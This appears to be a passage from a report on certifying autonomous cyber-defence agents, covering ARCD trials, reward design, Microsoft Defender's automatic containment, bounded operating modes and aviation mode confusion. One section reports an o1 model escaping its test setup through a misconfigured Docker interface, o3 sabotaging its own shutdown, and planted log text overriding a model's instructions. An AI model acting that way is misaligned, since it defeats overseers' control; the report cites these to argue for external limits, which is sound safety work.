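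The best-documented use of the process is the Demonstration Agent project. Applied Data Science Partners (ADSP), BMT and Frazer-Nash developed and trained the agents, and QinetiQ evaluated them. Training and the first evaluations took place in PrimAITE, a simulator that represents a network's connections, addresses, ports, traffic load, operating systems and services. It runs fast enough for training by trial and error. Dstl and QinetiQ released PrimAITE as open-source software in February 2024, by which time more than 20 projects were using it.

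Evaluators then moved the best agent to PalisAIDE, a cyber range (a network of virtual machines built for security exercises). It runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud and is much closer to a working network than PrimAITE. Connecting software called ARCHON lets evaluators run the same agent in either environment with little extra work, so they can compare its behaviour in the two.

Both environments represented a military communications network with two types of simulated attacker, a range of users and four mission objectives. QinetiQ scored each agent by how well the network met those objectives, using measures it calls mission success criteria. One such criterion might be whether an order reached a vehicle in time.

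Mission criteria are better evidence for a safety case than the reward an agent earns in training, because an agent's average reward can rise even when it is not learning to complete its task. Decision Lab, one of the programme's contractors, built a tool that identified agents with this problem.

### Harm on a quiet network

QinetiQ's main comparisons come from switching the attacker and the agent on and off.

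| Attacker | Agent | What the run shows |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | How well the mission goes on an ordinary day |
| On | Off | How much damage the attack does by itself |
| On | On | How much of that damage the agent prevents or repairs |
| Off | On | How much damage the agent does by itself |

The last row matters most for certification, because most networks are not under serious attack most of the time. Suppose that attacks occupy a fraction q of the network's working life. Let B be the improvement in mission success that the agent brings during an attack, and H the loss it causes when there is none. The agent does more good than harm only if

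qB > (1 − q)H

If attacks occur on one day in 100 and the agent raises mission success by 40 percentage points on those days, losing about 0.4 points on each quiet day would cancel that gain. An agent that lost half a point on each quiet day would do more harm than good over the year, but it would still look excellent in every test that included an attacker.

Quiet runs, which have no attacker, are also the easiest to interpret because the agent must have caused any loss compared with the baseline. The result doesn't depend on assumptions about how intruders behave, which are the weakest part of most safety arguments for these agents.

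Testing depends on realistic simulated users. Drawing on a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that an agent trained without simulated users may learn to defend the network well while badly disrupting normal traffic. In the factory, the simulated activity would have to include the technician's laptop and the month-end backup.

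Quiet runs cannot reveal mistakes that an agent makes only under attack. An agent might stop an intruder on one machine while needlessly cutting off two healthy servers. In the third row of the table, the benefit could outweigh the damage and hide it. A certifier should therefore ask for a separate count of unnecessary actions during attacks.

QinetiQ reports that it made all these comparisons and also tested how well the agents coped with different scenarios, but it gives no scores. So an outsider cannot tell how much the agent disrupted a healthy network, or how much its performance changed between PrimAITE and PalisAIDE. QinetiQ says that moving between the two environments exposed differences in how they were configured, and that more varied training could make future agents more robust.

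### When the network changes

Other ARCD contractors released some figures, mainly on whether an agent could defend a network it had not seen in training. The Smith Institute trained agents on a network of nine machines and moved them to one of fifty, where they won 88.4% of the time. Frazer-Nash describes this result as indicative. The figure also does not show what happened in the other 11.6% of runs. A certifier would care more about those, because an agent that is outwitted by an intruder has a different fault from one that disconnects too much.

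Another contractor, Trustworthy AI, used the language model GPT-4 to generate 80 network layouts with an average of 24 computers each. It trained agents on up to 60 of the layouts and tested them on the other 20. *AI vs. AI*, Miles's poster about the programme's work, reports that performance on the unseen layouts improved as the number of training layouts rose. The agents used a graph neural network, which treats machines and their connections as a graph and can accept graphs of different sizes. Such an agent could take in a fourteenth machine at the factory without a complete redesign, but its owner would still need evidence that it treats the new machine sensibly.

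Moving from a simulator to real software is a harder test than moving between simulated layouts. The CAGE Challenges run on a simulator called CybORG, which has an emulator that runs the same scenario on virtual machines. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) reports that in the original CybORG experiments, agents trained in simulation succeeded only 66% of the time in the emulator. CybORG's designers had built the emulator to match the simulator, but real factory networks are not designed to match one.

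### Attackers who study the agent

Most of these tests used scripted attackers such as B-line and Meander. BAE Systems, another ARCD contractor, instead used machine learning to train new attackers against the agent that had won the second CAGE Challenge, while keeping that agent fixed. Frazer-Nash reports that the agent was "highly exploitable" and that the trained attackers posed a greater threat to it than the scripted ones.

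BAE measured the weakness as *exploitability*, which is how much an attacker gains by switching from its present tactics to the best ones it can find against a particular defender. If u(r, b) is the attacker's payoff when attacker r faces defender b, then

exploitability = u(r*, b) − u(r₀, b)

where r₀ stands for the attacker's present tactics and r* for the best tactics that the search has found.

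To reduce exploitability, BAE alternated between training new attackers to beat the existing defenders and training new defenders to beat the existing attackers. It recorded the result of every pairing and calculated a weighted mix of defenders against which none of the recorded attackers could do better by changing tactics. The finished system uses the defenders in those proportions, so an attacker who has found one defender's weakness may not face that defender.

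Miles reports large reductions in exploitability, from 39.52 to −12.50 on the CAGE 2 network and from 0.01938 to 0.0036 (81%) in PrimAITE. Under the standard CAGE scoring, a gain of 39.52 would be worth about four steps of disruption at the operational server. The two environments use different payoffs, so the sizes of the figures are not comparable.

True exploitability cannot be lower than zero, because an attacker can always keep its present tactics. A value of −12.50 means that the search for better tactics ended with worse ones. Miles describes this outcome as "red unable to win", red being the attacker. It is good evidence that one common learning method no longer finds a weakness. But such a search gives only a lower limit on how exploitable an agent is, and a safety case needs an upper limit.

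A safety test would also need to reward the attacker differently. BAE's attackers were trained to beat the defender at the ordinary game. The same training method could produce an attacker that earns points for every healthy server the defender isolates, which would reveal more about the defender's harmful actions.

Human attackers may find tricks that trained attack agents miss. In ARCD's first exercise with human attackers, Accenture was to spend five days attacking Trustworthy AI's agent on a network with real attack and defence tools. Frazer-Nash's newsletter announced the exercise before it took place.

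### Scores that conceal what an agent does

The choice of reward can change an agent's behaviour in ways that an average score does not reveal. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared two types of reward. A dense reward, such as the CAGE formula, adds up several penalties at every step. A sparse reward is zero except in a few situations, such as when the attacker holds no machines.

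Most of their experiments used Yawning Titan, a very simple simulator, with networks of two to fifty machines. They trained 25 agents for each reward and configuration and ran each agent for 1,000 episodes. They then counted the machines the attacker had taken, including those it took and lost within a single step, which the usual scoring misses. The best sparse reward gave a point when the attacker held no machines and deducted one when it held them all. Under this reward the attacker held an average of 2.0 machines, compared with 6.2 under the usual dense reward. A sparse reward that only penalised total defeat did worst, at 10.3, because an improving agent rarely receives the penalty and so has little to learn from.

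They repeated the comparison on MiniCAGE, a faster version of the thirteen-machine factory network, with the B-line attacker. In this test, the best sparse reward gave a point when the attacker controlled no machines other than user machines.

| Measure | Standard CAGE reward | Best sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines, average | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Compromised machines, worst 5% of runs | 2.02 | 3.11 |
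| Full control gained over operational machines, per episode | 8.12 | 0.33 |
| Full control gained over enterprise machines, per episode | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Disruptions of the operational server, per episode | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards produce better and less risky agents. The Yawning Titan results support this, as does the steep fall in successful break-ins on the more important MiniCAGE machines. The sparse-reward agents also used the disruptive restore action less often, even though their reward did not penalise it. But they let the attacker disrupt the operational server about nine times as often as the standard-reward agents did, which Bates and colleagues describe as "slightly elevated", and their worst runs were worse. A factory owner who cares most about keeping production going might reasonably choose the agent with the standard reward. The average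 number of compromised machines differs by less than a tenth between the two, so it would not help the owner choose.

The results also depended heavily on the order of moves. Simulated attackers and defenders usually take turns in a fixed order, while real ones can act at any time. In the fifty-machine network, agents trained with the best sparse reward limited the attacker to 0.9 machines when the attacker always moved first. When the order varied at random, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, the attacker held 18 machines on average. These agents could not defend the network reliably under the random order even though they had trained under it.

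Problems of this sort are widespread in the research. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) selected 66 of 1,603 papers on reinforcement learning in security by relevance and academic standing, and two reviewers checked each one for eleven common pitfalls. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. The most common, in 71.2% of papers, concerned whether the agent had trained long enough for its behaviour to settle. In about a third of the papers, the simulated task broke a basic assumption of the learning method or did not properly represent the security problem.

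Only 27 of the 66 papers fully described the task the agent learned: what it could observe, what it could do, how the network responded and how the reward worked. Without all four, an assessor can't tell what a good score means. But just seven papers deal with autonomous network defence, and the rest cover subjects such as malware and intrusion detection, so the averages are only a rough guide to the quality of evidence about defence agents. The 2026 papers on pitfalls, reward design and training environments also share several authors, many of them at the Alan Turing Institute, which took part in ARCD, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

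### More realism, fewer trials

Hicks and colleagues describe two gaps between a simulator and a real network. The *virtualisation gap* covers every way the simulated machines, software, users and attackers differ from real ones. The *modelling gap* arises when developers turn the simulated world into a learning task by deciding what the agent sees, which actions it can take, how long a step lasts and what earns a reward. Running real software narrows only the virtualisation gap. Even on a perfect copy of the factory network, an agent would behave badly if its reward did not account for interruptions to production.

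Du and Kiekintveld try to narrow the virtualisation gap by training without a conventional simulator. Their "operational network" is a test network of eight virtual machines running real web, database and log-in services. Scripted users browse, transfer files and query the database, and isolating a machine actually cuts them off, but the network has no real users or intruders.

Trial and error is slow on such a network, so the FOE-Dreamer agent learns a model of how the network behaves and practises mostly inside that model. The model has separate parts for the effects of the defender's actions, users' ordinary activity and the attacker's habits. This helps the agent avoid attributing a burst of alerts to an intruder when an administrator caused it.

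FOE-Dreamer was trained for three days, and the experiment was repeated five times. Against a cautious attacker, which withdraws when it suspects a decoy, the agent averaged −48. Two standard learning methods scored −102 and −118 after the same amount of training, a set of hand-written rules scored −138, and doing nothing scored −178. Against a bolder attacker, FOE-Dreamer scored −38, the standard methods −76 and −84, and the rules −88. Without its separate treatment of users, FOE-Dreamer scored −62 against the cautious attacker and −48 against the bolder one. Removing the attacker model as well lowered these scores to −78 and −58.

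These are real gains in learning speed, but the score combines the attacker's progress with disruption to users. Du and Kiekintveld do not report disruption separately, so it may have risen or fallen while the score improved. They report that when the agent was unsure which kind of attacker it faced, it sometimes alternated between isolating a machine and rebooting it, which interrupted users for no benefit, but they did not count how often this happened. The agent also learned to prefer isolation to rebooting where both would work, because isolation took under a second and a reboot took two to six seconds.

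A related weakness in the design is that the model assumes users behave the same way whatever the defender does. Du and Kiekintveld acknowledge that containment breaks this assumption, because isolating or rebooting a machine ends its users' sessions. The model is therefore least accurate when predicting the harm the agent's own actions cause.

More realistic tests also produce statistical evidence more slowly. A fast simulator could produce in three weeks the 30,000 clean days that the factory agent's safety case requires. A network of real software runs in real time, so eight copies in parallel, the number Du and Kiekintveld used, would need more than ten years. Developers can use a fast simulator for the large count and check a sample of its results on a slower network. The count then supports a claim about the real network only as far as the sample shows that the simulator and the slower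 network agree, and the 66% success rate in the CybORG experiments suggests that they may not agree closely.

### Trials on physical equipment

ARCD tested a few agents on physical equipment rather than only on virtual machines. BMT and ADSP trained a group of cooperating agents to defend a ship's platform management system, which controls onboard machinery. They then installed the agents at Dstl's Porton Down site on a physical stand-in for the Royal Navy's system. Dstl wrote software to sit between the agents and the equipment, which reduced the equipment's differences from the simulator. Frazer-Nash calls the trial a world first for military industrial control systems.

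The public accounts report that the installation worked, but not how many attacks the agents faced, how many they stopped or whether they disrupted the machinery. The trial is therefore evidence that a learned agent can operate such equipment, but it doesn't show how often the agent would make mistakes. Any safety case for the ship would have to cover faults in the intermediate layer as well as in the agents.

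Exalens and Frazer-Nash put another agent on an experimental Dstl drone. During an attack, it offers "first aid" until experts can take over, either by taking containment actions or by recommending them to an operator who is not a security specialist. An earlier version had responded to a real cyberattack on a small robot. In the drone's first field trials, the agent's responses worked with the drone's systems, and Frazer-Nash planned more tests for January 2025. The developers also intended the agent to be the first ARCD agent with "rules of engagement" that restrict which actions it may choose.

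### Language models that plan a response

ADSP tested whether off-the-shelf language models could replace agents trained by reinforcement learning, which would remove the need for that training. Frazer-Nash reports "promise" from the first phase but gives no scores. It also reports slow responses and limited memory, which a second phase would address.

In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) fine-tuned a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on 68,000 examples of incident-response tasks and correct answers. During an incident, the system looks up current information about any vulnerabilities named in the logs. The model proposes several actions and predicts what would follow from each, and the system picks the one with the shortest expected recovery time. It presents the resulting plan to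 human operators as advice.

In tests on logs from past incidents, the system's recovery times were up to 22% shorter than those of much larger general-purpose models, and about as good as those of a reinforcement learning agent trained on each incident separately. The system can choose a hallucinated action, which looks plausible but is wrong or unrelated to the incident. Under certain assumptions, the chance of this has a proven upper limit, which falls as the system spends more time planning.

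Limiting hallucination does not limit the harm that a model's recommendations can cause. In one of their examples, the model faces a vulnerability it had not seen in training. It recommends specific fixes when it has the lookup, but recommends isolating the machine when it does not. Isolation is a relevant response to an intrusion, but isolating the factory's operational server would stop production. The example also suggests that a model that knows little about an attack may fall back on the more disruptive action.

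The model also both proposes the actions and predicts their effects, so its predictions are not an independent check on its proposals. If it fails to account for services that depend on a server, it will propose isolating that server and predict a quick recovery. The tests on past incidents would be unlikely to catch this mistake, because an incident log records what happened after the response people chose at the time, not which services a different response would have taken down.

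## Microsoft's automatic containment as an example of bounded operating modes

Companies already let a narrower kind of cyber defence agent act on their networks. Microsoft Defender, a suite of security products for businesses, has a feature called automatic attack disruption, which cuts off computers and suspends accounts during an attack without waiting for human approval. The agents in the British programme are meant to run a whole defence, but this feature can make only a few kinds of change. Customers can also exempt particular machines and accounts, and staff can reverse what it does. These restrictions matter for certification because an assessor can check them without understanding how the software reaches its decisions.

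### What triggers it and what it can do

Attack disruption combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud services into one "incident", a group of alerts that seem to belong to the same attack, whereas many automated response rules fire on a single alert. Microsoft says the software first establishes with high confidence that an attack is in progress, then identifies the machines and accounts the attacker controls and acts on those. Its decisions draw on neural networks, decision trees and small language models, so a customer could not predict them by reading a rule.

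The software can take five main actions. "Preview" is Microsoft's label for features it has released but not finished testing.

| Action | What it does | What limits the disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Blocks traffic to and from a suspicious machine | Staff can release the machine |
| Contain IP address (preview) | Blocks the network address of a machine that Defender does not manage | For critical machines, it uses more specific blocks |
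| Isolate device (preview) | Cuts a compromised machine off from nearly everything except security services | It ends automatically after a set time |
| Disable user | Suspends an account in the directory that controls log-ins | Staff can re-enable the account |
| Contain user | Makes protected machines refuse the account's log-ins, file access and connections | It is temporary, and the account stays active elsewhere |

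The last two actions show how the same decision can cause different amounts of disruption. An employee whose account the software disables by mistake can't log in to anything, but one whose account it contains can still use services outside the protected machines.

Microsoft added isolation, the newest action, because suspending a user's account does not stop an intruder who runs malicious code directly on a computer. It currently works only on employee workstations, not on servers. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* confirms that isolation lifts automatically after a defined period, though Microsoft's public descriptions do not give the length.

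### Exemptions and reversals

Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains that a customer can exempt user accounts, network addresses and groups of devices. Microsoft advises against this because an exempt machine is easier to attack. To turn the whole feature off, a customer has to open a support case. The alerts then continue, but the software no longer acts on them.

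The automation settings for device groups are easy to misread. There are five levels, from full automation to none, and the three in between are labelled "semi". According to Microsoft's configuration guide, attack disruption can still act without approval at the "semi" levels, and only "no automated response" prevents it. However, one "semi" level is described as requiring approval for all remediation actions, so a customer who chose it might expect to be asked before the software contains a machine. Mistaking which mode the software is in is known as mode confusion.

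Account exemptions also have a gap. According to Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*, they do not apply to responses triggered by custom detections, which are detection rules that customers write themselves. A custom detection may therefore still cause an exempt account to be suspended automatically.

To undo an action, staff select the machine or account and release it. They also need to know which actions are still in force. Microsoft notes that its main list of actions is a historical log and does not show whether a containment is still active, though a newer column, still in preview, does. The factory's night shift would need this information before taking over from an agent, because a list of the agent's actions that evening would not tell them which machines were still cut off.

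Other software can also reverse a containment action. Some companies run a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that such a script could re-enable an account that attack disruption had just suspended, restoring the intruder's access. A safety case for the agent would have to cover every other program that can change the same settings.

### The accuracy and speed claims

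Microsoft claims at least 99% confidence for containment actions and defines confidence as detector precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks. An undated post on Microsoft's security blog claims more than 99.99% and reports that Microsoft disabled or contained 120,000 compromised accounts in six months. If the precision figures applied to each account separately, 99% would allow about 1,200 mistakes in that period and 99.99% would allow 12.

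The blog post is a weak source for either number. It also claims that the likelihood of customers having their files encrypted fell by 300%, but a likelihood cannot fall by more than 100%. The 99% figure is more credible because the technical documentation states and defines it.

Microsoft claims that the software disrupts ransomware attacks in three minutes on average. In its most detailed example, an attack on the direct-selling company QNET, Microsoft reports that the software isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first alert. The software took 102 seconds to decide on isolation, 14 to start the procedure and 12 to complete it. The total is well under the average breakout time of 29 minutes that CrowdStrike reports, but longer than the fastest case of 27 seconds. It also excludes any malicious activity before the first alert. According to Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the malicious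 file at some point in the hour before the alert, although another part of the same account places the resulting activity at the time of the alert.

No outside organisation appears to have published a check of any of these figures. Microsoft picks the examples, decides which detections were correct and reports the results. It does have internal safeguards. It first runs new detectors in an audit mode, where they record the actions they would have taken but do not carry them out, and then releases them gradually. Experts review the software's activity around the clock. A certifier could ask for the audit-mode records, which would show how often a detector would have acted on a healthy network.

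A safety case needs to account for missed attacks and the disruption caused by containment, but even a well-tested precision figure would measure neither. If the software isolates an infected server, the detection counts as a success even if the isolation stops a factory.

### Why rare attacks produce many false alarms

A precision of 99% is much harder to achieve than it sounds, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. Suppose a company's network produces a million events a day, ten of which are real attacks. A detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent events. The number of false alarms each day is

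999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

If the detector also catches all ten attacks, it raises about 1,010 alarms a day, and only 1% of them are real. An agent that contained something after every alarm would act on about 1,000 harmless events a day.

To reach 99% precision on this network, the detector could raise only about one false alarm every ten days. It could wrongly flag only about one innocent event in ten million, a rate 10,000 times lower. Combining signals is a sensible way to reach that rate. If two detectors each flag one innocent event in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will flag the same innocent event only once in a million. But their mistakes may not be independent. In the QNET attack, two detection engines that Microsoft calls independent raised alerts within the same second. Both were examining the same activity on the same computer, and an unusual but harmless program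 might set off both.

Precision also depends on how often a network is attacked. Suppose another company has the same million events and the improved detector, but suffers a real attack only once in 100 days. It will get about ten false alarms in that time, so precision falls from 99% to about 9%. Microsoft's figure might therefore be correct across all its customers but far too high for one of them. A certificate should also state the false-alarm rate, which does not depend on how many attacks a customer faces.

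The effect can also help defenders. Microsoft argues that critical systems have fewer harmless events that resemble attacks, so an alert on one of them is more likely to be real. This is plausible for a server that does the same job every day, but it would be less true of the factory's operational server during a software update or a month-end backup.

### A different threshold for each machine

How confident the agent should be before it acts depends on what containment would cost. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, B the net benefit of stopping a real attack, and C the cost of needless containment. On average, acting gains pB from the real attacks and loses (1 − p)C from the false alarms. It is worth acting when

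pB > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C/(B + C)

This rule is the same as the earlier comparison between the harm from acting and the harm from waiting, except that the cost of containment is already subtracted from B. The values below, in pounds, are illustrative.

| Action | B | C | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 50,000 | 200 | 0.4% |
| Isolate an operational server | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 33% |
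| Block only file sharing on that server | 900,000 | 50,000 | 5% |

A single threshold for all three would be wrong. If the agent waited for 99% confidence, it would leave a laptop connected even with a 50% chance that an intruder controlled it, at an average cost of £24,900. If it used the laptop's threshold everywhere, it would isolate the operational server on a 1% suspicion, at an average cost of £485,000. The last row shows that a narrower action can help as much as a better detector. Blocking file sharing stops slightly fewer attacks in this example, but a mistake costs a tenth as much, so the agent can act on much weaker evidence.

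The calculation covers only one alert at a time. The detector with 1,000 false alarms a day is right 1% of the time, which is above the threshold for isolating a laptop. If every alarm concerned a laptop, isolating them all would prevent £500,000 of damage a day at a cost of £200,000, but 1,000 employees a day would lose the use of their computers. The help desk could not reconnect them all, and the cost of each mistake would rise well above £200. The agent therefore needs a limit on the number of machines it can isolate, as well as a threshold for isolating each one.

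The thresholds also assume that the agent's confidence is accurate, so that about a third of the alerts it rates at 33% are real. An attacker may be able to make that confidence inaccurate. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, describes a technique in which attackers trigger high-confidence detections to make an automated defence cut off its own organisation's access. A higher threshold gives little protection because the attacker is trying to produce convincing evidence. Enriquez calls for constraints on the whole system, which would limit the damage even when the agent is certain and wrong.

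### Four limits and four modes

A bounded mode limits an agent's actions, targets, rate and duration, and something other than the agent's own decision-making enforces those limits. Microsoft's product has versions of three of them: a short list of actions, customer-defined exemptions for targets, and a time limit on isolation. Its documentation does not mention a maximum number of machines or accounts that the software can contain at once.

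The factory agent could have four modes. A separate program, the mode controller, enforces the numbers in this table, which are invented for the thirteen-machine network.

| Mode | What the agent may do | When it enters | When it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Monitor, analyse machines and set up decoys | At start-up, or when the network differs from its recorded description | To Recommend, when the network has matched its description for an hour |
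| Recommend | Everything in Observe, and propose other changes for a person to approve | From Observe, or when Contain ends | To Contain, when an alert about a user machine passes that machine's threshold |
| Contain | Everything in Recommend, and isolate user machines without approval: at most two an hour and three at once, for up to 12 hours each | From Recommend only | To Recommend, after an hour without a new alert or when the agent reaches a limit |
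| Manual | Nothing, though staff can still see its data | From any mode, when a person takes over or the agent fails a health check | To Observe, when a person has reviewed every change still in force |

A change in the network also returns the agent from Recommend or Contain to Observe, which enforces requirement R3 in the safety case. Isolating or restoring the operational server, or a machine it depends on, always needs approval, as R1 and R2 require. The 33% threshold for that server determines only when the agent recommends isolation to a person.

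A mode change does not reconnect isolated machines. If it did, an intruder could reconnect an infected machine by making the agent fail its health check. Each isolation has its own timer, which runs on the mode controller and keeps running if the agent stops.

Microsoft made isolation end automatically after a set time to avoid prolonged disruption to a business, but this also reconnects an infected machine if nobody has cleaned it. The Dutch institute whose ticketing system was attacked took 19 hours to prepare its first response, so a 30-minute limit would have been useless there. A twelve-hour limit lets the factory's night shift leave a user machine for the day staff, but it would be far too long for a server whose isolation stops production.

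The table also makes testing easier. In Contain, the worst the agent can do by isolating machines is cut off three of the five user machines for 12 hours. An assessor can verify this by testing the mode controller, without estimating how often the agent makes mistakes. The top claim in the safety case concerned interruptions to the operational server, and the agent cannot isolate that server even if it misjudges an alert. The claim still depends on the map of dependencies, because if production turns out to need one of the user machines, the agent can stop the factory while staying within its limits.

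### Why something outside the agent must enforce the limits

A developer could train the agent to stay within the limits, or list them in a language model's instructions. Both methods depend on the part of the system most likely to be wrong. If an intruder planted text in a log file that caused the language model to ignore its instructions, the model would also ignore the limits.

Tests of language models suggest that this is more than a theoretical concern. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model (2024) describes a hacking exercise in which the target had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured Docker interface, which controls software containers, on the computer hosting the test. It used the interface to start a new copy of the target and obtain the answer. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, reported that a later OpenAI model, o3, sabotaged its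 own shutdown in some runs, even when instructed to allow it.

These results show that an instruction may not be enough to keep a capable model within its limits. They don't show how often a defence agent would exceed its limits, because neither model was defending a network. They are also much more relevant to agents built on language models than to agents with a fixed set of actions, from which a developer can simply remove an action.

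The simplest outside limit is a restriction on the agent's account. If the account has no permission to isolate the operational server, the agent cannot do so, whatever it decides. Microsoft's product does not follow this principle everywhere. According to Microsoft, the software by default uses the LocalSystem account on a company's own log-in server to suspend accounts there. LocalSystem has almost complete control of the machine, far more than this task requires. The customer's list of exemptions therefore protects an account only as long as Microsoft's software applies the list correctly. Customers can choose a different account for these actions, and a cautious customer would give it as few permissions as possible.

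Permissions can prevent an agent from isolating a particular server, but they usually cannot enforce a limit of two laptops an hour. To enforce such a limit, the mode controller has to count the agent's actions and check each proposed change before it takes effect. The controller must also run on a different machine, under an account that the agent cannot use, because an intruder who takes over the agent would otherwise remove the limits first.

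### Shaping what the agent prefers

Limits rule out the worst actions but do not help the agent choose well among the rest. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, developed a way for operators to change a trained agent's priorities without retraining it. At each step, a reinforcement learning agent gives every possible move a probability. Their method mixes these probabilities with a second set that favours whatever the operators want to protect:

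π(a) = (1 − α) × π_RL(a) + α × π_align(a)

Here π_RL(a) is the probability the trained agent gives move a, and π_align(a) is the probability based on the operators' priorities. With α at 0 the trained agent has full control, and with α at 1 only the priorities count. In the adaptive version, α is normally 0 and switches to 1 when the agent detects that an attacker has compromised a machine the operators want to protect.

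They tested the method on a modified CAGE network of 16 machines, and on larger versions of it. The network included three new servers, for passwords, a database and a website, which the agent's ordinary reward ignored. Operators could prioritise confidentiality, integrity or availability. The next table gives the results for availability, against an attacker who targeted the three kinds of server. "Loss" is a combined measure of the attacker's damage to those servers, and lower is better.

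| Agent | Reward, 16 machines | Loss, 16 machines | Reward, 46 machines | Loss, 46 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors only | −3,199 | 0.61 | −8,343 | 0.56 |
| Trained on the ordinary reward | −588 | 0.61 | −2,102 | 0.59 |
| The same agent with adaptive shaping | −1,842 | 0.08 | −11,206 | 0.08 |
| Trained with a bonus for protecting the servers | −1,146 | 0.01 | −2,974 | 0.48 |

On the small network, training with a bonus worked best. On the larger one, the agent trained that way barely protected the servers, while the shaped agent protected them as well as before. But shaping reduced the ordinary reward much more on the larger network. With 46 machines, the shaped agent scored worse on that reward than an agent that only watched. Mujtaba and colleagues call adaptive shaping "balanced and practical", which describes the results on the small network much better than this one. Shaping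 also reduced the ordinary reward less when the priority was confidentiality or integrity.

Certification requires limits on what an agent can do, but the mixing formula only makes some moves more likely and does not forbid any. The adaptive version reacts only after an attacker has compromised a protected server, and Mujtaba and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a gap of one step. The availability score counts damage by the attacker but not downtime that the agent causes, so restoring a compromised server improves the score even though the restore interrupts the service. A factory that asked such an agent to prioritise availability might get more restarts of the machines it most wanted to keep running.

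Shaping would be more useful inside a bounded mode. The factory's staff could raise the password server's priority during a busy week, and R2 would still stop the agent from restoring it without approval. If they set α badly, the agent would defend the network less well, but the limits on its actions would stay the same.

### Would the limits make the agent too slow or too predictable?

An agent that has to wait for approval may lose to an attacker who needs only seconds. This is little problem for user machines, because the factory's owner has approved their isolation in advance. The mode controller only checks a list, a counter and a clock, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. In the QNET attack, most of the delay came from deciding whether to act.

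The objection is much stronger for servers. If an intruder reaches the operational server at night, the agent can only recommend isolating it and wait. The owner can reduce the delay by having someone on call, or by approving a narrower action in advance, such as blocking file sharing. If neither is enough, the owner has to decide whether attacks at night are a bigger danger than mistaken isolations, and may reasonably choose to let the agent isolate the server itself.

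Limits on the rate of action can also fail in a large attack. Microsoft describes an attack in early 2024 in which intruders tried to encrypt about 2,100 user devices and 1,000 servers. An agent allowed to isolate two machines an hour would have been far too slow to stop it. For a large company, it would be better to limit the agent to a share of the machines, and to raise that share when several separate sources of evidence agree. The agent could also contain the accounts the attacker is using, since suspending one account may protect thousands of machines. The limit should then count the people and services each action affects, because a few actions could cause a great deal of disruption.

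Predictability is harder to deal with. An intruder who knows that the agent never isolates servers by itself will target the servers. One who knows about R3 could connect an unfamiliar device to the factory network, which would send the agent back to Observe and stop it from isolating anything. The owner could close this gap by changing R3 to let the agent still isolate the unfamiliar device, since production cannot yet depend on it.

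The agent can still be unpredictable within its limits, for example by varying where it places decoys or by switching between several trained defenders, as BAE's system does. If the limits are kept outside the agent, an attacker who steals a copy of it does not get the factory's list of protected machines or its thresholds. The attacker may still discover some of them by provoking the agent and watching what happens, so the owner should test the defences assuming the attacker knows every limit.

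## Mode confusion, from airliners to network defence

Limiting what an agent may do in each mode does little to help a technician who is mistaken about its current mode. Someone who thinks the factory agent can only recommend changes will reconnect a machine without expecting the agent to cut it off again. Airlines have struggled with this kind of mode confusion for decades, and aviation researchers have developed ways to check a design for it before the system is used.

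### The Strasbourg crash

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud with its autopilot on. The pilots apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at their speed meant losing about 800 feet a minute. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet a minute. It hit a mountain about 45 seconds later, and 87 of the 96 people on board died.

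The autopilot's control panel made the two descents easy to confuse. Pilots could set a descent as an angle or as a vertical speed, using a button to switch between the two modes. Both used the same knob and the same small window. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a case study from the US Federal Aviation Administration, an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a speed of 3,300 feet a minute as "-33". A label in the window named the active mode, but its letters were about a third the size of the digits.

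The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) judged it "quite probable" that the pilots had mistaken the mode or set the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the control unit had malfunctioned. The investigators could not be certain, partly because the aircraft's recorders did not capture what the panel had displayed. Flight International reported that a court later acquitted Airbus's chief engineer of charges relating to the design. Investigators of a network outage would also struggle to confirm mode confusion if the agent logged its actions but not what its console showed the staff.

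If the pilots did confuse the modes, the panel's layout may help explain why. They had to choose the mode with a button in the middle, then set the descent with a knob well to the right. The aircraft would descend even if they skipped the first step. The Commission argued that people under pressure keep the steps that produce the result they want and drop those that seem less important.

The pilots also failed to notice how steeply they were descending. Both were concentrating on lining up with the runway, and neither knew the aircraft well. The captain had flown it for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61. The co-pilot should have announced six changes of autopilot mode in the last part of the flight, but announced none. Twenty-eight seconds before the crash, the captain extended the airbrakes because the aircraft was going too fast, apparently without asking why.

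According to the FAA, the A320's certification conditions already required the cockpit to show the active mode, and it did. A second display also drew a box around each new mode for ten seconds, but a pilot had to look almost straight at it to read the label. A certifier who only checked that a defence agent's console displays its mode would therefore learn little about whether staff will notice a change. After the crash, the A320's display window was updated to show a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "-3300", which is much harder to mistake for an angle.

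### Six design features that cause confusion

In 1997 Nancy Leveson, whose criticism of safety cases came up earlier, and her colleagues published a list of six design features that can lead to mode confusion. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, repeats the list and applies it to an autopilot. Each feature could also appear in a cyber defence agent.

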